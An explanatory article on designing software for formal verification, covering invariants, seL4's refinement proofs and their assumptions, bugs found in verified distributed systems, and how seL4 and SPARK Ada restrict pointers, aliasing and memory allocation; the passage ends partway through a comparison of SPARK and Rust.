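# Designing software for verifiability: seL4, SPARK Ada and restricted languages

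## What a program proof needs, and which features obstruct it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program behaves as intended. A program counts as verified when separate software has checked every step of a proof that the program has a stated property under stated assumptions. Most software is too large and complex for this, so some engineers plan for the proof from the start. They keep the part on which a system's safety or security depends as small as they can, and they write it without the language features that make programs hard to reason about. The best-known result is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code matches a precise description of what it should do. SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language, applies the same approach to industrial code.

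Restrictions of this kind cost speed, convenience and features. Whether a designer should accept one depends on what it does for the proof.

Testing, the usual alternative to proof, checks one run at a time. A program with two 32-bit inputs has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take more than five hundred years. Careful review can also miss bugs. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had slipped through extensive design reviews, code reviews and tests. A proof covers all inputs at once. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces this idea to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing and to later ones by Robert Floyd (1967) and C. A. R. Hoare (1969).

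### A five-line program and its proof

The program below divides one whole number by another by repeated subtraction.

```
precondition:   a ≥ 0 and b > 0

    q := 0
    r := a
    while r ≥ b do
        r := r − b
        q := q + 1

postcondition:  a = b·q + r and 0 ≤ r < b
```

With a = 17 and b = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and q ends at 3.

The lines above and below the code are its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The specification is a contract in which the caller must ensure the precondition and the program then guarantees the postcondition, here that q and r are the quotient and the remainder. If the caller passes b = 0, the precondition is violated and the contract guarantees nothing about the result.

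Nobody can prove the contract by following the loop pass by pass, because the number of passes depends on the inputs. The standard device is an invariant, a statement about the program's state that is true at the start and that every operation preserves. For this loop it is "a = b·q + r and r ≥ 0". The proof then comes down to three verification conditions, logical formulas that a tool can generate from the code, the contract and the invariant:

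- On entry: if a ≥ 0, then a = b·0 + a and a ≥ 0.
- On each pass: if a = b·q + r and r ≥ b, then a = b·(q + 1) + (r − b) and r − b ≥ 0.
- On exit: if a = b·q + r and r ≥ 0 and r < b, then a = b·q + r and 0 ≤ r < b.

School algebra settles all of them. In practice, people use an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data. Solvers are fragile. Donaldson (2026) describes how renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out. Somebody also has to think of the invariant. On real systems, invariants account for much of the work. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that around 80% of the properties they proved about the kernel concerned preserving invariants.

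The conditions above also hold when b = 0, even though the loop then never ends. They establish only that any answer the loop returns is correct. Proving termination requires a separate argument, which here is that r decreases by at least one on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

A proof is also no better than its specification. Without "0 ≤ r < b" in the postcondition, a program that sets q to 0 and r to a, then stops, is provably correct. Gaps like this are easy to leave. In IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019), the procedure Replace puts a given character at a given position in a string, and its postcondition is that the position holds that character. A version that also overwrote the neighbouring character would satisfy it. No proof can close the gap completely, because what people expect of a program is informal, as Heiser (2026) points out in *seL4*. A short specification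 gives a reviewer less to get wrong, and seL4's top-level specification is a third the size of its C code.

### What a proof covers and what it assumes

A large system needs a specification longer than a line of algebra. Its developers often write a second, more abstract description of the whole system and prove that the detailed program refines it, meaning that the abstract description allows every behaviour of the program. The abstract description can leave choices open. If the specification of division asked only for a remainder between −b and b, it would allow both 17 = 5·3 + 2 and 17 = 5·4 − 3, and the loop above, which always gives quotient 3 and remainder 2, would refine it. Klein and colleagues explain that any property stated as a precondition and postcondition that holds of the abstract description also holds of the program, so developers can prove further properties of this kind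 using the simpler description.

Functional correctness is the property that a program behaves only as its specification allows. Many projects aim for less, commonly the absence of run-time errors such as dividing by zero, overflowing an integer or reading outside an array. Ruling out these errors is useful because attackers exploit them, but a division program that always sets the quotient q and remainder r to zero is also free of them, and its answers are wrong. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, from AdaCore, the company behind the SPARK tools, describes five levels, from lowest to highest: code within the permitted subset, correct initialization and data flow, absence of run-time errors, proof of key integrity properties, and full functional proof. AdaCore says the highest level is seldom applicable because of its cost.

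Even a proof of functional correctness can miss things that matter, because the specification can leave them out. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching. The paper's theorem covers which outputs are legal, but not whether any output ever arrives or whether one program can learn another's data.

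Every proof also relies on unproved assumptions. These are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. The term comes from the US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) reports that those criteria require the mechanism that controls access to resist tampering, be impossible to bypass, and be small enough for complete assurance.

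For the division program, the trusted computing base includes the compiler, the processor, the proof tools and the meaning assigned to the language. That meaning matters because the same function can give different results in different languages. Bernardi and colleagues ran a textbook factorial function on the number 30 in Haskell and OCaml. Haskell returned the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml, whose ordinary integers have a fixed size and wrap around, returned 458793068007522304. The division loop does not overflow, because neither q nor r ever exceeds a.

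Projects differ in what they assume to be correct. In 2009, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the compiled bytes of xv6, so they did not have to trust the compiler, but they still relied on the proof checker and a formal model of the machine. Such models can also be wrong. During the work, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor that RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the standard, had adopted.

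### Why no tool can verify every program

No tool can take any program and any specification and always return a correct yes or no. Around 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that this is impossible even for the question of whether a program eventually stops, called the halting problem. If a program H could always answer that question, we could write a program G that runs H on G's own text, then loops forever if H answers that G stops, and stops if H answers that G runs forever. H's answer about G would be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

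In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, given any program A, we can build a program that runs A, discards its result and then runs the five lines above. This program finishes and meets the division contract exactly when A stops. A tool that could always recognise correct division programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

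None of this rules out proofs about particular programs, such as the one just given for the division loop. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) likewise notes that Rice's theorem excludes a machine that decides the property for every function, but leaves open whether a machine can decide it for a particular one. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state a program might reach. But Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components, so exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible.

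Verification projects respond in three ways, often in combination.

One approach is to have people write the proof and leave only the checking to the machine. They work in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, which mechanically checks every step. This works for almost any property but takes a lot of labour, which AI is reducing. Donaldson finds large language models "shockingly good" at producing invariants and proofs, and nobody has to trust the results because the checker rejects faulty proofs. A person still has to read the specification, since the checker can't determine whether the theorem is the right one to prove.

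Another response is to restrict the language. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the halting problem is decidable for some languages expressive enough for writing device drivers, and that Rocq accepts only recursion whose form guarantees that it terminates. Most language subsets for everyday programming are less restrictive, leaving correctness undecidable in general but keeping the verification conditions simple enough for a solver to handle most of them.

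The remaining option is a sound checker, which never accepts a program lacking the property but may refuse some programs that have it. The type systems of ordinary languages work like this. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, which the type checker rejects even though the function can run without error. Likewise, a checker that accepts only loops with a limit fixed in advance would refuse the division program, even though that program always stops, and the programmer would have to rewrite it. Some analysis tools deliberately give up soundness in a few known places to handle large programs. That may be reasonable for a graphical interface, but these tools can no longer guarantee that every program they accept has the property.

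In a survey first published in Japanese in 2012, Hashimoto and colleagues rated proof assistants best for the range of properties they can establish and worst for cost. They gave safe programming languages the opposite ratings. The cost ratings predate AI-written proofs.

### The features that cause most trouble

According to Klein and colleagues, the difficulty of a proof depends on how complex each statement is, how much of the program's state it can modify, and how complex the property is. The division program is easy on every count. Each line changes one named variable, and nothing else can touch it. Six common features spoil that arrangement:

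- Unrestricted pointers: an assignment through a pointer may change data that other parts of the program know by another name (aliasing), which puts every invariant about that data in doubt.
- Dynamic allocation: memory can run out, or the program can release it while a pointer to it survives, so the proof has to track which memory is in use at every moment.
- Unbounded loops and recursion: each loop needs an invariant and an argument that it ends, and recursion needs the equivalent plus a limit on how much stack memory it consumes.
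- Calls through pointers: the proof cannot rely on the contract of the called function until it has established which function the pointer leads to.
- Side effects in expressions: C leaves open the order in which a program evaluates f() + g(), so the sum can have two different values if f changes something that g reads.
- Concurrency: another thread or an interrupt may alter the state between any two steps, so the proof has to hold for every possible interleaving.

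In each case, a step that looks local may affect or depend on code elsewhere. Klein and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that keeps its queues as linked lists. The proof must show that the scheduler's own functions keep the lists in order and that no other pointer operation in the kernel damages them. For seL4, they ruled out calls through function pointers and taking a local variable's address, and required proof that functions were free of side effects wherever the order of evaluation could matter. They describe the resulting subset of C as a compromise between convenience for the proof and "the hoops the kernel programmers were willing to jump through". Some of the excluded features would have been easy to support, but seL4 did not need them.

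The xv6 proof suggests that these features make verification more laborious but not impossible. Nobody designed the xv6 kernel for verification. It runs on several processor cores, shares memory between them under fine-grained locks and takes interrupts while its own code is running. Kaashoek and Zeldovich nevertheless completed the proof in 102 days, with AI agents doing much of the proof writing under close human direction. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long and covers 6,657 lines of C and assembly. That is roughly 240 lines of proof for each line of code, against about 23 for seL4 in 2009, though the ratios are not strictly comparable because the xv6 proof goes down to individual machine instructions and the hardware beneath them. Still, the xv6 result makes it hard to maintain that concurrency puts the verification of a small kernel out of reach. The case for restrictions has to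 rest on the effort they save and on what they allow people to prove beyond the xv6 theorem.

### Microkernels and capabilities

A program's size affects how hard it is to verify as much as its language does. The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault there can undermine everything else. A microkernel contains only the mechanisms that cannot be provided outside the kernel. File systems, network software and nearly all device drivers run as ordinary isolated programs, which exchange messages through the kernel by inter-process communication (IPC). Heiser, one of the creators of seL4, puts the microkernel's size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's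 size.

Isolated programs still need controlled ways to communicate, and seL4 provides them through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, together with the rights to use it. A program cannot access an object without a capability for it, and the owner of a capability can revoke any access it has delegated.

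## Choosing the core and the theorem, as seL4 did

The seL4 team followed the minimality principle, Heiser's name for the rule that defines a microkernel, so strictly that the kernel contains only one device driver, for the scheduler's timer. When any other device raises an interrupt, the kernel blocks further interrupts from that device, notifies its driver, and lifts the block once the driver acknowledges the interrupt.

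The seL4 team also moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel. The kernel checks that a new object fits inside a free region and does not overlap another object, but code outside the kernel decides how much memory each program gets. The team then had to prove only that the mechanism works, not that the allocation policy is sensible. The kernel that remained in 2009 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler.

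Moving code out of the kernel does not necessarily remove it from the trusted computing base. Klein and colleagues make this point about the memory manager, which the rest of the system may depend on wherever it runs. Moving it out does allow someone to verify it separately, relying on the kernel's proved behaviour.

Drivers pose a similar problem when their devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device write to memory without involving the processor and so could let it overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore lists as an assumption that DMA devices behave well, and calls for their drivers to be verified. Hardware called an IOMMU can confine these devices, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified version of seL4 takes it into account.

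Small size also makes the kernel itself harder to divide into independent modules. If verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size n, splitting the specification into k equal and independent modules would reduce the effort from n² to k(n/k)² = n²/k. Heiser explains that seL4 can't benefit much from this, because the functions left in a minimal kernel depend heavily on one another. The team simplified the proof in other ways. They divided most kernel calls into a checking phase, which validates the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, and an execution phase, which cannot fail, so a failed call never leaves half-finished work to undo.

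Other projects had proved only that a small kernel keeps its partitions' data separate. The seL4 team chose to prove functional correctness, a much stronger property that takes more work to prove. This let them do the later security proofs on the specification instead of the C code, which they estimate cut the effort of those proofs by at least a factor of ten.

### From a Haskell prototype to C

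Operating-system developers usually design upwards from the hardware, because performance depends on its details. Proof specialists prefer to start from a simple abstract model. As a compromise, the seL4 team built a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional language that both groups could read and that forces programmers to make changes to global state explicit. The design cycle had four steps:

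1. Developers wrote or changed a feature in the Haskell prototype, including the low-level management of the hardware.
2. They linked the prototype to a hardware simulator. The simulator ran ordinary compiled programs and passed each system call or fault to the prototype, which computed the result. Part of an existing embedded operating system, Iguana, ran this way.
3. A tool translated the prototype into Isabelle/HOL. To make this possible, the developers kept to a subset of Haskell and proved that every function terminates.
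4. Whatever the simulation and the proof revealed went back into the design. Once the design was stable, developers rewrote it by hand in C.

A bug in the translation tool would not invalidate the final theorem, because the theorem relates the C code to definitions inside Isabelle/HOL and does not involve the Haskell program.

The team did not ship the Haskell version because Haskell programs need a runtime system, which is much larger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify. The runtime also relies on garbage collection, which is unsuitable for systems that must respond within a fixed time. Generating the C code automatically would have simplified the proof but prevented most of the hand optimisation that a fast microkernel needs.

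The prototype also seems to have improved the code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that new kernel programmers who experimented directly in C often broke invariants by accident, because C let them change any state they could reach. Working in Haskell made this less common, although the paper describes the evidence as anecdotal.

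### Three descriptions of one scheduler

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. The executable specification, which came from the Haskell prototype, describes how the kernel does it. The third description is the C code. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ:

```
Abstract specification
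    switch to any runnable thread, or to the idle thread

Executable specification
    for each priority, from highest to lowest:
        for each thread in the queue for that priority:
            if the thread is runnable, switch to it and stop
            otherwise remove it from the queue
    switch to the idle thread
```

Suppose thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 3, and both are runnable. Thread D has priority 7 and is still in its queue, but it is waiting for a message. The abstract specification allows the kernel to run A, B or the idle thread. Under the executable specification, the kernel always removes D from its queue, finds nothing at priority 6, and switches to A.

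The abstract specification constrains the scheduler so little that a kernel that always ran the idle thread would satisfy it. The rule that higher-priority threads run first appears only in the executable specification, so anyone who relies on it has to read that more detailed specification.

The C code implements the queues with arrays, structures and pointers. The queues duplicate information in each thread's record so that the kernel can find a high-priority thread quickly, and the team had to prove that the two copies always agree. For example, the C function that changes a thread's priority must also move a waiting thread from its old queue to the new one. If it changed only the record, the scheduler would later find the thread in the wrong queue.

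Proving anything about C code also requires an exact definition of what the code means. The team modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes, then defined types, structures and pointer arithmetic on top of it. For every pointer access, their tools generate a condition that the pointer is non-null and correctly aligned.

### The refinement theorem

For seL4, refinement concerns the behaviour that user programs can observe. Checking whole runs would be hopeless, since a kernel can run indefinitely. The team used a standard technique called forward simulation, which reduces the problem to single steps:

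1. Define a relation R(s, σ), meaning that the detailed state s represents the abstract state σ. Related states must look the same to user programs.
2. Show that the two systems start in related states.
3. Take any related states s and σ, and any step that the detailed system can make from s to a new state s′. Show that the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

The new states are also related, so the same argument applies to each later step. Every run of the detailed system therefore has a matching abstract run.

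In the scheduler example, the detailed step is the switch to thread A. The relation R guarantees that A is also runnable in the abstract state, so the abstract scheduler can choose A. The abstract scheduler could also have chosen B, but the detailed scheduler does not have to match that choice.

The steps include those of user programs, which the model allows to change any memory open to them in any way. The result therefore covers buggy and malicious programs. Klein and colleagues proved two theorems:

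- The executable specification refines the abstract specification.
- The C code refines the executable specification.

The C code therefore refines the abstract specification. The team also proved that the kernel never crashes or performs an undefined operation, and that every kernel call finishes and returns to the user program. Like the theorems, these results hold only under the assumptions described below.

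### The invariants behind the theorem

The condition on single steps is often false for states that the kernel can never reach, such as one in which a pointer leads to the wrong kind of object. The team had to exclude these states by proving invariants, more than 150 in all. They fall into four groups:

- Low-level memory invariants: for example, no object lies at address 0, and objects do not overlap.
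- Typing invariants: every reference that the kernel might use leads to an object of the expected type.
- Data-structure invariants: the back links in a doubly linked list are correct, and other lists end where they should.
- Algorithmic invariants, which are specific to seL4: for example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists, that thread is waiting for a reply.

A type-safe language would have guaranteed part of the low-level memory and typing invariants without a separate proof. But the algorithmic invariants were the most complex and took most of the proof effort, and no general-purpose language guarantees those. Even typing was difficult in two places, where the kernel removes an object and where it reuses an object's memory for another type. For a kernel like seL4, a safer language would therefore leave most of the functional-correctness proof still to be done.

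The invariants were another reason the team wanted a middle layer. The team proved nearly all of the invariants on the two specifications, where they did not have to deal with the details of C, and could then use them in the proof about the C code.

### What the team assumed, then and now

Klein and colleagues describe the gaps in the 2009 proof as a decision about where to spend limited resources. Most of them remain:

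| Assumed correct in 2009 | Position now |
|---|---|
| Compiler and linker | No longer assumed where binary verification applies |
| Hand-written assembly code | Still assumed; about 340 lines on Arm |
| Boot code | Still assumed; about 1,200 lines |
| Management of caches and of the TLB, which stores recent address translations | Still assumed |
| Hardware | Still assumed |

The proof is also weaker for the kernel's own use of virtual memory. The team proved conditions intended to ensure that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs, but the proof assistant could not check that the list was complete.

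The compiler was the largest program on the list. The usual one, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and might interpret C differently from the model in Isabelle/HOL. The team first tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own correctness proof. The verified kernel crashed when built with CompCert because the scripts controlling the linker, which combines the compiled pieces into one program, relied on an assumption about GCC. That was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem appeared to cover only programs that strictly follow the C standard, which seL4 deliberately breaks in places, for instance by converting integers into pointers.

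The team then decided to check the compiler's output instead of the compiler, an approach called translation validation. Their tools work on one function at a time:

1. A tool converts the function's machine code into logic, using a formal model of the Arm instruction set that researchers had tested extensively against real processors.
2. Other tools convert both this version and the meaning of the original C function into a simple common language of graphs.
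3. SMT solvers try to prove that the machine-code version refines the C version.

By 2014, Klein and colleagues had verified the machine code of every C function in the original proof, compiled at GCC's moderate optimisation level. They still assumed that the functions that access the hardware directly were correct. At the higher optimisation level that developers normally use, the method succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Users must still trust the checking tools, including the solvers, but they no longer have to trust all of GCC and the linker.

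### Which versions of seL4 the proof covers

Only particular configurations of seL4 are verified. The table combines the Foundation's list with later news from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. The fast path in the table is an optional, hand-optimised route for the most common messages between programs.

| Configuration | Functional correctness of the C code | Binary verification |
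|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | Complete | Complete for the verified C code |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Complete | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Complete | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Complete except for the fast path | Complete |
| 64-bit x86 | Complete except for the fast path | Not listed |
| MCS, a version with stronger control of processor time | Complete on RISC-V since June 2026; in progress on AArch64 | Not listed |
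| Kernel running on several processor cores | Unverified; work on a version with a separate kernel on each core is under way | None |

The entry for RISC-V binaries comes from *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. Support also varies between boards. The seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a matching proof configuration for every physical Arm board, but for only one RISC-V board, the HiFive Unleashed.

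An assessor needs to check the exact configuration because an unverified option can contain ordinary bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a crash caused by a bug in the x86 virtual machine support that had been present since version 4.0.0. Any thread with two common kinds of capability could trigger the crash, but the bug affected no verified configuration.

### Bugs shared with the specification

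Klein and colleagues write that a cynic might say their proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as its specification. In 2009 they accepted this, but replied that the shorter specification is easier to examine and that whole classes of bugs are absent from the code. In 2014 they added that the best protection is to write down what users require and prove that the specification satisfies it, as they had done for several security properties.

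The strongest reply is that the proof rules out classes of bugs, such as null pointer dereferences and buffer overflows, however badly the specification describes what the kernel should do. Having people examine the specification gives less certainty, because a reader could miss that the abstract scheduler, though easy to read, allows the kernel to do nothing. Proving further properties helps only with requirements that somebody has thought to write down.

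How often specifications are the problem in practice is an empirical question. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed the code and specifications and tested the systems with deliberately awkward network and disk behaviour, such as duplicated packets and interrupted writes. They found 16 bugs:

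| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it received part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

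The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the protocols the servers use to coordinate. These protocols are notoriously difficult to implement. In one year of bug reports for four widely used but unverified systems, the researchers counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, but the result suggests that the proofs prevented bugs in the parts they covered.

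Fonseca and colleagues explain this by redundancy. A programmer's mistake is enough to make unverified code violate its intended property, but in a verified component the specification or the checking tool must also have a matching flaw that hides the mistake. This is a better answer to the cynic than the size of the specification, though it is weaker when the same people write the code and the specification and share a misunderstanding.

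The IronFleet specification bug shows how such a flaw can go unnoticed. The real server handled repeated requests correctly, but when the researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug, because they had a different understanding of the consistency property they had proved. They added a comment to the code explaining the limit.

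One crash occurred inside verified code, when a recursive function in Verdi ran out of stack memory because a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function met its specification, but the proof had not covered memory use.

The study is small, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. Still, knowing where the bugs were is useful to a designer. The faulty connecting layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically had a few hundred lines each, a tiny part of the trusted computing base. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting layer. Their tests aimed at these boundaries detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

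Designers can also test a specification by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether verification fails. If the broken program still passes, the specification may be too weak. Fonseca and colleagues used this method on IronFleet. *MutDafny* (2025) applies it systematically to programs in Dafny, the language used for IronFleet's proofs, and its evaluation covered 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

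The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that no functional-correctness defects have been found in verified code since 2009, but that some defects have been found in every class of unverified code. For example, in July 2026 the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* fixed a possible kernel crash in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm, the architecture with the most complete proofs. The kernel had not checked whether a page was still mapped before operating on its cache entries. For the next release, developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover even in verified configurations. The Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of the issues they fixed.

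## Restricting memory allocation and aliasing

The C function below takes the number that y points to and adds it twice to the number that x points to.

```c
void add_twice(int *x, int *y)
{
    *x = *x + *y;
    *x = *x + *y;
}
```

If x and y point to separate variables that both hold 3, the first variable goes from 3 to 6 to 9. If they point to the same variable, the first line also changes \*y to 6, and the result is 12.

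The natural postcondition is that \*x ends at its old value plus twice the old value of \*y. That is false in the second case, so the contract needs a precondition that x and y do not overlap, which every caller must establish. *Safe Pointers in SPARK 2014* (Jaloyan, 2017) gives a similar example, which the C verification tool Frama-C can prove once the programmer adds a clause specifying that the pointers are separate. With ten pointers, a proof may have to show that all 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs are separate. *Borrowing Safe Pointers from Rust in SPARK* (Jaloyan, Moy and Paskevich, 2018) describes this burden as acceptable for simple functions that call no others, but overwhelming for data structures with many pointers. Automatic provers also struggle with the extra conditions.

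Some aliasing is harmless. Apple's *Theory pointers_to_locals* (2022) gives the example of a function that swaps two numbers and works even if both pointers point to the same variable. The function reads both numbers before it writes either, whereas add_twice reads \*y again after changing \*x. A simple rule against aliasing will therefore reject some correct programs.

### Untyped memory in seL4

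The seL4 kernel needs memory for its own objects, such as thread records and page tables. Free memory starts as "untyped", and programs hold capabilities for regions of it. A program with such a capability can ask the kernel to divide the region or turn part of it into a kernel object, which is called retyping. A program that creates too many objects uses up only memory it has authority over. Klein and colleagues chose this design mainly to get precise guarantees about memory consumption, but it also kept allocation policy out of the proof.

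According to the seL4 documentation, each untyped capability has a watermark that separates used memory from free memory. If a program creates two 4 KB objects in a 16 KB region, the watermark moves to 8 KB, and the next object goes above it.

Reusing memory is harder because the kernel must first ensure that no usable reference to the old object remains. If it turned a deleted thread's memory into a page table while a pointer to the thread still existed elsewhere, a write through that pointer would corrupt the page table.

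To do this, it keeps a tree that records which capability each capability came from. The kernel can use the tree to find and invalidate every capability for a region. Alternatively, it can wait until the untyped capability for the region has no children left, which it can check with a single pointer comparison. The team had to prove that this local test rules out dangerous references anywhere in the system. Their argument, in simplified form, uses four invariants:

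- If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
- If an untyped capability covers part of another capability's region, it is a descendant of that capability in the tree.
- If a capability points to an object inside an untyped region, it is a descendant of the untyped capability for that region.
- If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly.

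Now take an untyped capability U that has no children:

1. No capability points to an object in U's region, because it would be a descendant of U. For the same reason, no other untyped capability covers just part of the region.
2. No object in the region contains references to other objects, because a capability to it would then exist.
3. No object x elsewhere refers to an object y in the region, because y would then contain a reference leading back to x, which step 2 rules out.

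The kernel can therefore safely give the memory a new type. The team also had to prove that deletion preserves these invariants and that the pointer comparison correctly detects whether U has children. The kernel temporarily leaves some dangling references, for example in Arm page tables, but the team proved that it never uses them.

The design makes memory management harder for the programs that run on seL4. The documentation for Open Se Cura's *libsel4allocman*, a library that manages memory for them, describes a circular problem. To create an object, a program needs a slot for the new capability. Slots come from untyped memory, and the program needs ordinary memory to keep track of them. But getting ordinary memory means creating another object, which needs a slot. This problem arises only if a program tracks, frees and reuses everything it allocates.

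### Why seL4's C code cannot point to local variables

The seL4 proof treats a function's local variables as separate from the memory that pointers can reach, so the team banned taking a local variable's address. According to an answer in the seL4 forum thread *How to verify C functions with array parameters using Isabelle*, without this ban any write through a pointer could change any local variable of the same type, and the proof would have to re-establish the values of all of them after each write. It would also have to show that no pointer to a local variable outlives the function call, and that the stack, where C keeps these variables, has enough room.

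The person asking had declared a structure as a local variable and passed an array inside it to another function. C passes arrays by address, so the seL4 tools rejected the code. The suggested fixes were to make the structure global or to pass the whole structure by value.

Klein and colleagues call this their most far-reaching restriction, because C programmers often return large results through a pointer to a local variable. They avoided pointer parameters where they could and used pointers to global variables elsewhere. This has a drawback too, since global variables usually need invariants that the whole kernel must preserve.

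Later tools can do without the ban on pointers to local variables. Apple describes one for Isabelle/HOL that treats the stack as part of ordinary memory. When a function needs a pointer to a local variable, the model gives a free piece of stack the variable's type, then marks it as free again when the function ends. Most of the tool's layers assume that the stack never runs out. seL4 could adopt something similar, but according to the forum answer, the change would be substantial and would probably break existing proofs. The seL4 developers had so far written all the code they needed without this change.

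### SPARK's rules for parameters

SPARK originally excluded pointers altogether. Aliasing could still arise, because an Ada compiler may pass a large parameter by reference, which creates a pointer that the programmer never sees. Ada programmers mark each parameter as "in" (the subprogram may only read it), "out" (it sets the value) or "in out" (it may do both). AdaCore's *Language Restrictions* summarises the rules that SPARK adds:

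- Two parameters that the subprogram can change must not overlap.
- A parameter that it can change must not overlap one that it can only read, unless the compiler always copies the read-only one.
- A parameter that it can change must not overlap a global variable that the subprogram uses.
- A read-only parameter must not overlap such a global variable either, unless the compiler always copies the parameter.

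Here is the earlier function in SPARK:

```ada
procedure Add_Twice (X : in out Integer; Y : in Integer) is
begin
   X := X + Y;
   X := X + Y;
end Add_Twice;
```

If A holds 3, the call Add_Twice (A, A) is legal and sets A to 9, because Ada always passes integers by copy, so Y stays at 3. SPARK would reject the call if Y were also "in out". It would also reject a similar call in which Y was a read-only record that the compiler might pass by reference. A programmer can therefore give Add_Twice its natural postcondition without adding a precondition that the parameters don't overlap.

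AdaCore notes that SPARK does not detect aliasing that arises when a programmer places a variable at a chosen memory address, which Ada allows.

### Moving and borrowing pointers in SPARK

SPARK added support for pointers by adopting ownership, an idea from the systems programming language Rust. Under ownership, data may have either one writer or several readers at any time. In the example below, X and Y are pointers to integers.

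```ada
1   X := new Integer'(10);
2   Y := X;                       -- move
3   Y.all := 11;
4   declare
5      B : access Integer := Y;   -- borrow
6   begin
7      B.all := B.all + 1;
8   end;
9   Y.all := Y.all + 1;
```

- Line 1 allocates an integer, and X becomes its owner. The program refers to the integer itself as X.all.
- Line 2 copies the pointer. In ordinary Ada, X and Y would now be aliases. In SPARK, ownership moves to Y, and the program may not read or write X.all until it gives X a new value.
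- Line 3 changes the integer to 11.
- Line 5 lends the integer to B. The program may not use Y.all while B exists.
- Line 7 changes the integer to 12. B disappears at line 8 and ownership returns to Y.
- Line 9 changes the integer to 13.

If line 5 used "access constant Integer", B would be an observer. The program could then read the integer through both B and Y but change it through neither. AdaCore's *Pointer Support, Ownership, and Dynamic Memory Management* explains that SPARK uses the type of the pointer on the left of an assignment to determine whether the assignment moves, borrows or observes.

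The original design by Jaloyan and colleagues tracks permissions statement by statement. Each path to data, such as X or X.all, has read permission, write permission, both or neither. After line 2, X is write-only, so the program can make it point to something else but cannot dereference it, and X.all has no permission. If only one branch of a conditional moves X, the checker treats X as moved afterwards. It also rejects a loop if any permission is weaker at the end of an iteration than at the start.

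Jaloyan and colleagues proved for a miniature version of SPARK that, under these rules, whenever two different paths lead to the same memory and one has permission to write, the other has no permission at all. Their theorem covers only runs that terminate.

As a result, the proof tool can treat a pointer as a container that is either empty or holds a value, and "Y := X" as a copy of that value. Changing Y.all doesn't affect any other accessible variable, so the tool needs no conditions to rule out aliasing within the 45 pairs. AdaCore says that without ownership, the tool would have to assume that any two references might be aliases, or the programmer would have to state which ones could be.

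Ownership also helps with memory leaks, since the owner is responsible for freeing the data. The tool checks for leaks when a program overwrites a pointer, lets one go out of scope, or frees memory that contains pointers. If a procedure ended after line 9, the tool would report a possible leak because Y would still own the integer.

Rust would also reject reading X after the move or lending the same data to two writers at once. The main differences are:

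- **Null pointers:** ordinary Rust references cannot be null. SPARK pointers can, so the proof tool has to show that a pointer is not null wherever the program follows it.
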